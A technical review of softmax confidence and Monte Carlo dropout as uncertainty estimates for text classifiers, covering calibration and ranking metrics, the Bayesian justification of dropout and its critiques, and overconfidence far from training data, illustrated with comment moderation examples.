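# Softmax Confidence and Monte Carlo Dropout as Uncertainty Estimates for Text Classification

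## Confidence scores for text classifiers and how they are judged

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes. It might mark a comment as toxic or acceptable, or file a news story under sport, politics or finance. Classifiers built on neural networks usually also produce a confidence score, which is an estimate of how likely the prediction is to be right. People who run these classifiers use the score to decide which predictions to accept and which to check by hand.

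In comment moderation, a typical case, a news site receives more comments than its moderators can read, so a classifier handles most of them and sends a small share to people. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, simulated this arrangement with BERT, an encoder pretrained on general text and then trained on labelled examples of the task. The simulated moderators could read between 0.1% and 20% of the comments. One strategy sent them the comments with the highest predicted toxicity, and the other sent the most uncertain comments, those with predicted toxicity closest to 50%. On comments from the same source as the training data, the combined system performed better at every review share when moderators received the uncertain comments, and the choice of strategy affected performance more than the choice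 of model.

Medical services face the same limit on human attention. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* tested AI tools on messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and found no tool accurate enough to sort them alone. A workflow that sent clinicians every message flagged by at least two tools missed 5 hazards per 1,000 messages, but it raised 878 alerts per 1,000, so clinicians would have had to read nearly all of them. The diagnostic classifier in *CLIN-LLM* instead used a threshold on an uncertainty score and flagged about 18% of test cases for an expert.

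Softmax confidence comes from one ordinary run of the network, so it takes the least computation of any score. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout runs the same text many times, randomly switching off parts of the network each time, and combines the outputs. The repeated runs take more computing time, so in practice users need to know when softmax confidence is good enough.

### From logits to a score

The last layer of a classifier with $K$ classes produces $K$ numbers, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. They can take any value. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

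$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and softmax confidence is that probability, $\max_k p_k$. For example, if a moderation model with three classes (acceptable, insult, threat) gives a comment logits of 3, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which give probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The model predicts "acceptable" with a softmax confidence of 0.84.

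This score ignores how the remaining probability divides among the other classes. Predictive entropy takes in the whole distribution:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability, and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. For the comment above, it is 0.52 out of a maximum of 1.10.

With two classes, entropy and softmax confidence always rank texts in the same order of uncertainty, so either measure selects the same texts for review. With three or more classes, the rankings can differ. For example, a text with class probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 has a higher maximum probability than one with 0.50, 0.50 and 0, but also a higher entropy (0.95 against 0.69 nats). A moderator who starts with the least certain texts would therefore review the second text before the first when using softmax confidence, and the reverse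 when using entropy.

### Temperature scaling and deep ensembles

Softmax confidence often runs too high. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, offered one likely reason. Once a network classifies almost every training example correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by pushing the probabilities closer to 1. They proposed a correction, temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a single positive number $T$ before the softmax:

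$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 softens the probabilities and one below 1 sharpens them. At $T=2$, the confidence for the example comment drops from 0.84 to 0.63, and the entropy rises from 0.52 to 0.91. The engineer leaves the network's weights unchanged and fits only $T$, by minimising the negative log-likelihood (defined below) on labelled validation data.

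Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same factor, so it changes neither the order of the classes for a given text nor the accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, proved that any other linear rescaling of the logits changes the predicted class for some input. They also showed that if the validation set contains at least one mistake, there is exactly one best temperature and a simple search will find it. If the set contains no mistakes, as a small one might, the fit drives $T$ towards zero and every confidence towards 1, which would make overconfidence worse. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, found that the fitted temperature becomes less useful as the test data become less like the validation set.

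Temperature scaling still needs only one pass per text. Any score from a single pass with fixed weights counts as deterministic confidence, whether or not a temperature has gone into it. A deep ensemble gives that up. Its builder trains $M$ networks separately from different random starts and averages their probabilities:

$$\bar p_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)}$$

Kivlichan and colleagues used an ensemble of ten BERT models, which requires ten rounds of training and ten passes for each comment. MC dropout is a related method that needs less computation because it gets its varied predictions from one trained network.

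### Sources of uncertainty and kinds of test data

The case for ensembles and MC dropout rests on distinguishing two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data. Two raters may interpret the same sarcastic comment or annotation guideline differently, and collecting more such comments will not resolve the disagreement. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. A toxicity classifier may encounter a slur or deliberate misspelling that was absent from its training data, in which case more training data would help.

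A network with fixed weights gives one probability distribution per text, which Kivlichan and colleagues treat as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty would appear as disagreement among the predictions of different sets of weights that all fit the training data, so a single pass cannot measure it. A softmax confidence of 0.55 might mean that people would disagree about the comment, or that the training data contained nothing like it. The difference may not matter much to a moderator, since either kind of comment deserves review. It is worse when a comment unlike anything in the training data still gets a confidence of 0.99.

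How often that happens depends on the test data, and three situations need separate names:

- In-distribution data come from the same source as the training data.
- Dataset shift changes the texts but leaves the right label among the known classes. The moderation study trained on Wikipedia discussion comments from 2004–2015 and then moved to comments on news sites from 2015–2017. The topics and vocabulary differ, yet each comment is still either toxic or not.
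- An out-of-distribution (OOD) input belongs to none of the classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, produced such inputs by training a classifier on 15 of the 20 subjects in a collection of newsgroup posts and testing it on the other five.

This report follows Ovadia and colleagues in distinguishing shifted from OOD data, but the distinction is not used consistently in the literature. Hendrycks and Gimpel count product reviews as out-of-distribution for a classifier of film reviews, although a product review is still positive or negative, which makes this dataset shift in the terms used here. Under dataset shift every prediction is right or wrong, so accuracy and calibration can still be measured. An OOD input has no right answer, so the only thing left to test is whether confidence falls. Difficulty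 also varies within both kinds of data. For OOD inputs, Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, separates near ones, which resemble the training data and are hard to detect, from far ones, which are easy to detect.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the predictions it makes at 90% confidence, 90% should be correct. No single prediction can show this, so the measurement always needs a whole dataset. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, weighted by the size of the bin:

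$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a two-class moderation model makes 100 predictions. Sixty have a mean confidence of 0.95, and 54 of them are right, an accuracy of 0.90. The other 40 have a mean confidence of 0.70, and 26 are right, an accuracy of 0.65. Then

$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times |0.90 - 0.95| + 0.4 \times |0.65 - 0.70| = 0.05$$

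The model is overconfident by five percentage points throughout.

Guo and colleagues measured ECE with 15 bins before and after temperature scaling, on text classifiers that predate pretrained encoders. ECE fell from 8.02% to 4.11% on 20 Newsgroups and from 6.63% to 1.84% on film reviews labeled positive or negative. On Reuters news stories, it rose from 0.85% to 0.91%. The Reuters classifier had almost no miscalibration to remove, and such a small change could come from how the data fell into bins.

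Binning is a weakness of ECE. Overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out, and changing the number of bins changes the result. This form of ECE also measures calibration only for the top class, so the probabilities for the other classes can be wrong without affecting it.

### Ranking

A moderator with time for 40 comments has little use for exact probabilities. What counts is that the classifier's mistakes sit near the top of the review queue. The standard measure of this is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Applied to errors, it is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

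$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5. The example has 80 right and 20 wrong predictions, which form 1,600 pairs of one right and one wrong prediction. If every prediction has exactly the mean confidence of its group, the right one has the higher confidence in 54 × 14 = 756 pairs and ties in 688. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.69. Some papers also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which is hard to compare across datasets because it depends heavily on how common errors are.

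Selective prediction puts the ranking to use. The system accepts a prediction if its confidence reaches a threshold $\tau$ and abstains otherwise, often by handing the text to a person. Coverage is the share it accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those. With $e_i = 1$ for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equal to 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise:

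$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \mathbb{1}[c_i \ge \tau], \qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i e_i\,\mathbb{1}[c_i \ge \tau]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[c_i \ge \tau]}$$

Varying the threshold traces out the risk-coverage curve. The example model has a risk of 20% at full coverage, which falls to 10% when a threshold of 0.9 leaves 60 predictions. Kivlichan and colleagues describe the same trade-off using the combined accuracy of the model and its human reviewers. If people review a share $\alpha$ of the texts and always label them correctly, the combined accuracy is the model's own accuracy plus $\alpha$ times the share of reviewed texts that the model had wrong. Sending the 40 texts below the threshold to moderators catches 14 errors and raises accuracy from 80% to 94%. Sending 40 random texts would catch 8 errors on average and raise accuracy to 88%. Real moderators make mistakes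 too, so both figures are upper limits.

Researchers often summarize the risk-coverage curve by the area under it (AURC; lower is better), but they disagree about how to interpret this number. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) points out that the curve also depends on accuracy. An ensemble that makes fewer mistakes can have a lower curve than a single model without being any better at distinguishing its mistakes from its correct predictions. AUROC has the opposite limitation, because it doesn't account for how many errors there are.

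Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object to AURC on other grounds. Selective risk divides by the number of accepted predictions, which is very small when the confidence threshold is strict. If the most confident prediction is wrong, the risk is 100% at the first point on the curve and at least 50% at the second, so a few very confident mistakes can dominate the area. They propose dividing by all $n$ predictions instead, which changed the ranking of methods on five of their six datasets. A narrow win on AURC is therefore weak evidence that one confidence score is better than another.

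### Proper scoring rules, and why ECE is not one

Confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated, as measured by ECE, and still be useless for ranking. If we replace every confidence in the same 100 predictions with 0.80, the model's average accuracy, all the predictions fall into one bin where confidence and accuracy are both 0.80, so ECE is zero. But every pair of predictions is now tied, so AUROC is 0.5 and no threshold separates a doubtful comment from a clear one.

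A proper scoring rule guards against this. It is a measure whose expected value is best when the stated probabilities are the true ones, so that no other statement can do better on average. The two common examples are the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood (NLL), and for both lower is better. With $y_{ik} = 1$ if text $i$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_{i,y_i}$ for the probability given to the true class:

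$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2, \qquad \text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_{i,y_i}$$

Some definitions omit the division by $K$, which changes the scale of the Brier score but not the comparison between methods. The score is proper, which is easy to check for two classes. If a comment is toxic with true probability $q$ and the model predicts probability $p$, the expected Brier score is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$. Its derivative with respect to $p$ is $2(p-q)$, so the only minimum is at $p = q$.

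ECE fails this test, as Ovadia and colleagues note. A model that ignores the text and always predicts the overall frequency of each class is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores give no information about any particular text. It gets the best possible ECE, as does a model that assigns the true class probabilities to each text. The table compares three sets of confidences for the same 100 predictions.

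| Confidence in the two groups | ECE | Brier | NLL | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.70 (original) | 0.05 | 0.1475 | 0.469 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 and 0.65 (corrected) | 0 | 0.1450 | 0.454 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 and 0.80 (constant) | 0 | 0.1600 | 0.500 | 0.50 |

The constant score beats the original on ECE but is the worst of the three on the Brier score and NLL. The Brier score equals the uncertainty in the outcomes, minus resolution (how far the groups differ from the average), plus the squared calibration error. For the original confidences, this is 0.16 − 0.015 + 0.0025 = 0.1475. The constant score has no calibration error but also no resolution, so its Brier score rises to 0.16.

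The corrected row is close to what temperature scaling would achieve, since $T = 1.35$ turns 0.95 into 0.90 and 0.70 into 0.65. AUROC does not change because, with two classes, changing the temperature cannot reorder the texts by confidence. With more classes the order can change. For example, a text with probabilities 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19 initially has higher confidence than one with 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, but at $T = 2$ their confidences are 0.47 and 0.52.

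High average confidence on errors does not by itself show miscalibration. In the corrected row, the 20 errors have an average confidence of 72.5%, yet the ECE is zero. Hendrycks and Gimpel took a similar figure, an average confidence of 74% on the film reviews that a simple classifier got wrong, as a sign that softmax probabilities mislead. Their AUROC for the same classifier was 82%, which indicates a fair ranking.

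Proper scoring rules also have drawbacks. NLL penalizes rare confident mistakes heavily. A probability of 0.001 for the true class adds 6.9 to the total, about as much as ten predictions of 0.5. The Brier score can hide poor performance on a rare class. When Kivlichan and colleagues moved their plain BERT classifier from Wikipedia to news comments, its Brier score improved from 0.055 to 0.025, but its AUROC for telling toxic from acceptable comments dropped from 0.97 to 0.78. Only about 2.5% of the news comments were toxic, against 9.6% on Wikipedia, so a model that gave low probabilities of toxicity was nearly always close to the label.

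Comparisons on text often report both calibration and ranking. In *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification*, Holm, Wright and Augenstein (2022) computed expected calibration error (ECE) for softmax confidence and for MC dropout. To test the ranking, they removed the 10% to 40% of texts that were least certain under each method and scored the classifier again on the rest.

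## How Monte Carlo dropout works and what it approximates

Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Engineers adopted it as a way to limit overfitting with little extra computation. Overfitting happens when a network fits the quirks of its training examples and then does worse on new ones. Because dropout can switch off any unit at any moment, the network has to spread what it learns over many units.

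The engineer picks a dropout rate $d$, the probability of switching off a unit. For every training example, the program draws a new mask, a list with a 0 for each dropped unit and a 1 for each remaining one. It multiplies the units' outputs by the mask and usually divides the result by $1-d$ to keep the average output unchanged. For example, with a dropout rate of 0.25, the mask (1, 0, 1, 1) turns outputs of 0.6, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.2 into 0.8, 0, 1.2 and 1.6.

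After training, engineers normally turn dropout off, and a single pass with every unit active gives softmax confidence. MC dropout leaves it on:

1. Keep the trained weights as they are and leave the dropout layers active.
2. Draw new masks, run the text through the network and record the softmax probabilities.
3. Repeat the second step until there are $T$ sets of probabilities.
4. Average them class by class:

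$$\bar p_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_k^{(t)}$$

Monte Carlo dropout works on any network trained with dropout, without retraining. Because the masks are random, the same text gets a slightly different score each time. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), who introduced the method in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, used 1,000 passes for their graphs but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate of the mean. If a class probability has a standard deviation of 0.2 across passes, its average has a standard error of 0.06 after 10 passes and 0.02 after 100. Two comments whose scores differ by less than this standard error could swap places in a moderator's queue from one run to the next.

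### The Bayesian argument

Gal and Ghahramani also gave a reason to read the differences between passes as uncertainty. In Bayesian statistics, the training data do not single out one correct set of weights. They make some sets more plausible than others. The analyst starts with a prior distribution $p(\omega)$ over the weights $\omega$, and Bayes' rule combines it with the training data $D$ to give the posterior $p(\omega \mid D)$. The prediction for a text $x$ is then an average over all possible weights, with the plausible ones counting for more:

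$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \omega)\, p(\omega \mid D)\, d\omega$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network, because it has one dimension for every weight and the posterior has no simple formula. Variational inference gets around the problem by replacing the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(\omega)$ and fitting it to be as close to the posterior as possible. Gal and Ghahramani chose the distribution that dropout itself produces. If $M_i$ is the learned weight matrix of layer $i$ and $z_i$ is the random mask on its inputs, a draw from $q$ is

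$$W_i = M_i\,\mathrm{diag}(z_i), \qquad z_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(1-d)$$

Each draw is the trained network with some columns of its weight matrices set to zero. The usual measure of the distance between $q$ and the posterior is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Minimising it amounts to minimising

$$-\sum_{n}\int q(\omega)\ln p(y_n \mid x_n, \omega)\,d\omega \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\bigr)$$

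The sum measures how badly weights drawn from $q$ predict the training labels. One random draw per example gives an unbiased estimate of it, and dropout training makes this draw when it samples a mask for each example. The KL term penalizes $q$ for moving away from the prior. For a normal prior centred on zero, Gal and Ghahramani approximate this term by a weighted sum of the squared weights, which is the common "weight decay" penalty. On this argument, anyone who trains a network with dropout and weight decay has already fitted $q$.

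At test time, $q$ takes the place of the posterior, and $T$ random draws take the place of the integral:

$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx \int p(y \mid x, \omega)\, q(\omega)\, d\omega \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y \mid x, \omega_t)$$

The last expression is the average from step 4. "Monte Carlo" means estimating an integral from random draws. More passes reduce the sampling error but not the gap between $q$ and the true posterior, which most critics of the method object to.

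The formal result relates networks with dropout before every weight layer to a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that places a distribution over functions. Gal and Ghahramani supported it with experiments on ten regression datasets, and MC dropout had a higher test log-likelihood than two other approximate Bayesian methods on all ten. For classification, they gave a digit recogniser a handwritten 1 rotated to twelve angles and ran 100 passes for each. The network predicted a 5 at two of the angles, but its outputs at those angles varied so much between passes that Gal and Ghahramani would have sent the image to a person.

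### Scores from several passes

The passes produce $T$ probability distributions for each text, and there are several ways to turn them into one number:

- The maximum mean probability, $\max_k \bar p_k$, is the counterpart of softmax confidence.
- The entropy of the mean, $H(\bar p)$, is the predictive entropy of the averaged probabilities and measures total uncertainty.
- The variance across passes looks at the predicted class $c$ alone: $s^2 = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_t \bigl(p_c^{(t)} - \bar p_c\bigr)^2$.
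- Mutual information is the entropy of the mean minus the average entropy of the single passes: $I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p^{(t)})$. It also goes by the name BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, because researchers use it to choose which examples people should label next.
- Dropout entropy counts each pass as one vote for its most probable class. If class $k$ receives a share $v_k$ of the votes, the score is $-\sum_k v_k \ln v_k$.

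Mutual information is total uncertainty minus the average entropy of the single passes. That average is the uncertainty that would remain if the weights were known, so it represents the aleatoric part. Mutual information comes from disagreement about the weights and represents the epistemic part. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) used this kind of split to find informative data points for a model to learn from.

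Suppose a moderation model runs two passes on each of two comments. Comment A gets a probability of 0.60 for "toxic" both times, while comment B gets 0.99 and then 0.21.

| Score | Text A (0.60, 0.60) | Text B (0.99, 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum mean probability | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Entropy of the mean (nats) | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| Average entropy of the passes (nats) | 0.673 | 0.285 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0 | 0.388 |
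| Variance across passes | 0 | 0.304 |
| Dropout entropy (nats) | 0 | 0.693 |

The passes agree completely on A and disagree on B, yet both texts have the same maximum mean probability and the same entropy of the mean. Averaging hides the disagreement that sampling was meant to reveal. An experiment that scores MC dropout only by its averaged probabilities therefore tests whether averaging helps, but not whether disagreement between passes carries extra information.

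Averaging the passes changes the confidence. The ordinary pass approximates an average over masks by using each unit's average strength. For text B, the two passes correspond to gaps of 4.6 and −1.3 between the "toxic" and "acceptable" logits. A single pass with the average gap, 1.6, would have a softmax confidence of 0.84, whereas averaging the probabilities gives 0.60. For text A, the two methods agree. MC dropout can thus act like a temperature above 1 that varies from text to text, lowering confidence most where the passes differ.

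Mutual information is zero for a text with 0.99 in both passes, just as it is for text A, even though the model's probabilities imply a 1% chance of error on the first text and a 40% chance on A. A moderator looking for mistakes would want to see A early in the queue, so the entropy of the mean is a better way to rank texts for review. Mutual information is more useful for finding texts where more training data might help.

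Dropout entropy is cruder because it leaves out how strongly each pass favours its class. Two passes that give a class probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 get the highest possible score, although they barely differ and their mutual information is 0.0002. With two classes and ten passes, the score can take only six values, so many texts will tie.

*Dirichlet-Based Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks* (Hoblos, Dridi and colleagues, 2026) scores uncertainty by comparing the variance between passes with $\bar p_c(1-\bar p_c)$, roughly the largest variance possible for a mean of $\bar p_c$. Adding noise to passenger records from the Titanic cut accuracy from 77.6% to 62.9% but raised the median uncertainty only from 0.026 to 0.028. On records from an unrelated dataset about forest fires, the median rose to 2.0.

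The formulas also don't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty as cleanly as the names imply. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either type depending on the model and its inputs. For instance, a sarcastic reply may be ambiguous when the classifier's input is only the reply, but clear when the input also includes the comment above it.

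### Full and last-layer dropout

Full dropout draws masks throughout the network, so every pass has to run the whole network. Ten passes take about ten times the computation of softmax confidence. Last-layer dropout applies a mask only to the units that feed the final classification layer. Everything before that point is the same in every pass, so the program computes it once and repeats only the last step.

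On paper, last-layer dropout saves nearly all the extra computation of Monte Carlo dropout for a pretrained encoder. The twelve layers of the standard BERT model contain about 85 million weights, which the program applies to every token (a word or part of a word) in the text. A final layer for three classes has 768 × 3 = 2,304 weights and runs once per text. Ten passes of last-layer dropout therefore require one full pass plus about 23,000 multiplications.

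Gal and Ghahramani point out that the passes can run in parallel, so that full dropout takes no longer than an ordinary prediction, but this requires spare hardware. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that devices with limited resources may have to run the passes one after another, which makes the method clearly slower. Even in parallel, ten passes use ten times the computation, which a site that classifies millions of comments still has to pay for.

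Last-layer dropout saves computation, but it limits disagreement between passes to what the final weights can produce, because every pass starts from the same internal representation of the text. If the encoder represents an unfamiliar slur much like a harmless word, every pass inherits that mistake. In Bayesian terms, the method treats the final layer as uncertain and the rest of the network as known. Gal and Ghahramani's digit recogniser had the same restriction, because it used dropout only before the last layer. The 2019 benchmark tests how last-layer dropout performs under dataset shift.

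### The dropout rate and the amount of data

With last-layer dropout, it is easy to work out where the spread between passes comes from. If $h_j$ is the value of unit $j$ and $w_{kj}$ is its weight for class $k$, the variance of that class's logit is

$$\mathrm{Var}(z_k) = \frac{d}{1-d}\sum_j (w_{kj}h_j)^2$$

For the same weights, raising the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies the variance by nine. The formula has no term for how many training examples resembled the text, so the variance is larger for an unfamiliar text only if that text produces larger contributions $w_{kj}h_j$.

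A Bayesian posterior, by contrast, narrows as data accumulate. Suppose 6 out of 10 comments containing a certain phrase are toxic. Starting from a uniform prior, the posterior for the true share of toxic comments has a standard deviation of 0.14. If 600 out of 1,000 are toxic, the standard deviation falls to 0.015.

Ian Osband argued in 2016 that the spread of dropout's predictions need not shrink as the training data grows. In 2018, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proved a simple version of this claim in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Dropout training minimises an average loss, and copying the whole dataset leaves that average unchanged. A network trained on ten comments therefore has the same best weights and the same spread as one trained on a hundred copies of each comment.

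Osband and colleagues concede that the example is somewhat contrived. Exact copies contain no new information, so an analyst who knew about the copying would not want the uncertainty to shrink either. The lemma also keeps the weight decay fixed, while in Gal and Ghahramani's derivation it should fall as the dataset grows. But lowering it would not solve the problem with a fixed dropout rate, because weaker weight decay allows larger weights, which would tend to widen the spread.

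In the main reply to this criticism, *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) agree that a network with a fixed dropout rate can lower its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, which eventually stops it fitting the data. They therefore learn the rate during training. To make this possible with ordinary gradient methods, they replace the mask of zeros and ones with values that vary smoothly between 0 and 1 and mostly lie near the ends. A term in the training objective pushes the rate towards 0.5, but its influence fades as the number of examples grows.

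They tested this on points scattered around a straight line. The learned dropout rates were close to 0.5 with 10 points and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the epistemic uncertainty shrank as it should. Gal had already proved in *Deep Insights*, a chapter of his 2016 doctoral thesis, that the best dropout rate in linear regression goes to zero with unlimited data.

The same chapter reports mixed results from tuning the dropout rate in deeper networks. Under one assumed noise level, the variational objective was best at a rate of 0.5, even though using no dropout gave a better test log-likelihood. This conflict disappeared with a thousand times more data. Osband and colleagues add that learning the rate doesn't guarantee how quickly the approximation improves or how close it is to exact Bayesian inference.

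Many users choose the dropout rate for reasons other than getting a spread of the right size. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) searched over dropout rates and chose 12.5% because it gave the best accuracy. BERT's default rate is 10%, which people can keep when they fine-tune it. The variance or mutual information from such a model is therefore safer to use for ranking texts than as an absolute amount of uncertainty.

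### Whether the procedure is Bayesian

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) went further in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* and called the method "essentially non-Bayesian". Their argument starts from the shape of $q$. A network with $P$ droppable weights has $2^P$ possible masks, so $q$ puts all its probability on a finite set of points. Training moves a single set of weights, and every other point is a copy of that set with some entries zeroed. As a result, $q$ has many separate peaks even when the true posterior has one, and the positions of those peaks reflect the masks rather than the data.

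Le Folgoc and colleagues tested MC dropout on a regression problem with ten weights, small enough to calculate the exact posterior. None of the 1,024 masked versions matched the true model, so MC dropout gave it a probability of zero, and the KL divergence from the exact posterior was infinite. Approximations that used normal distributions had divergences between 0.8 and 4.2. They suggest instead that dropout changes the model by adding a prior that favours zero weights. On this reading, the procedure finds one best set of weights and draws the masks from the prior, without fitting the masks to the data.

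The infinite divergence is less serious than it sounds. Any finite collection of networks, including a deep ensemble, also has infinite divergence because it puts zero probability on nearly all sets of weights. A moderator needs good predictions, and two very different distributions over weights can lead to similar ones. The point about the peaks is more serious because it gives a reason to expect the disagreement between passes to be misleading.

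Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, found a related gap in Gal and Ghahramani's original derivation. The KL divergence between the dropout distribution and the true posterior is undefined, because dropout puts probability on sets of weights to which the posterior gives none. The original derivation avoided this by replacing each point with a very narrow normal distribution. Hron and colleagues showed that this repair is a special case of a more general limit, which leads to a well-defined objective they named quasi-KL. The training procedure still has a mathematical justification, but it differs from that of standard variational inference.

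Recent authors still disagree about whether to call MC dropout Bayesian. Gillis and Trappenberg group it with methods that sample from a posterior, and *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) counts it as Bayesian but criticises the fixed mask as too rigid. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) also accepts the Bayesian reading, but calls the approximation crude and says it often underestimates epistemic uncertainty.

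In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) compared MC dropout with a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network by fitting curves to 15, 50 or 150 points, with a gap in the middle of the range. The Gaussian process and the Bayesian neural network both became less certain inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but MC dropout's predictions had roughly the same spread everywhere. When they combined dropout networks trained from different random starts, the uncertainty did widen where data were missing. However, this requires training several networks, and MC dropout is attractive because it needs only one.

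These networks had only two hidden layers of 32 units each and a fixed dropout rate of 0.15. Gal recommends large networks for good uncertainty estimates. In Gal and Ghahramani's original experiment, which used five layers of 1,024 units, uncertainty grew with distance from the data for one type of unit but levelled off for another. The result therefore depends on the architecture, and we cannot tell from curve fitting on a few dozen points how a fine-tuned BERT will behave.

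Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, tested two-class classifiers, which are closer to the case of text, though their three datasets were synthetic. They compared MC dropout with three other neural methods, two of them ensembles, and with two classical Bayesian models. All six were reasonably well calibrated on the test sets. None of the neural methods consistently became more uncertain far from the training data, so this weakness is not unique to dropout, and using a full ensemble did not reliably remove it.

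## Why softmax confidence carries information, and why it can fail far from the training data

A softmax classifier can learn that its classes overlap. If half of the raters call a certain kind of sarcastic comment toxic, the training loss is lowest when the classifier gives such comments a probability of 0.5. The standard criticism is that nothing similar happens where there are no training data, because the loss measures errors only on the training examples. Confidence on an unfamiliar text is therefore a by-product of fitting the familiar ones. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani, 2024) illustrates this with an image classifier trained on cats and dogs. Given a picture of a cactus, the classifier still has to divide its probability between the two animals, and in the example it gives one of them 0.85. Training does nothing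 to encourage an even split, which would at least signal doubt.

Softmax confidence can keep rising as inputs move further from the training data. Suppose a classifier's only input is the number of insulting words in a comment, and the gap between its "toxic" and "acceptable" logits is that number minus 2. The probability of "toxic" is then 0.73 for three insulting words and 0.95 for five. If no training comment had more than five, a moderator's list of 30 banned insults would be unlike anything in the data, but the classifier would still give "toxic" a probability above 0.999999.

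### Scaling an input without limit

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that multiplying almost any input $x$ by a large enough number $\alpha$ also brings the softmax confidence of many deep networks arbitrarily close to 1. Their theorem covers networks made of linear layers and ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive one unchanged.

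The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear in pieces. As long as no unit switches between zero and positive, the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant, $Vx + a$. The switching points divide the space of inputs into a finite number of convex regions, each with its own $V$ and $a$. As $\alpha$ grows, the input $\alpha x$ moves along a straight line. A straight line cannot return to a convex region after leaving it, so beyond some value of $\alpha$ the input stays in one region for good. There the gap between the logits of the top class $k$ and any other class $j$ is

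$$\alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$$

where $v_k$ is the row of $V$ for class $k$. The first term grows without limit and the second stays fixed, so the softmax probability of class $k$ tends to 1. The argument fails only if two rows of $V$ are identical, which Hein and colleagues think hardly ever happens in a trained network. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because it divides the gap by a fixed number and a larger $\alpha$ makes up for it.

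They also scaled images of random noise to find the smallest scaling factor $\alpha$ that produced 99.9% confidence. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8.1 and 28.1 for networks trained on three collections of colour images.

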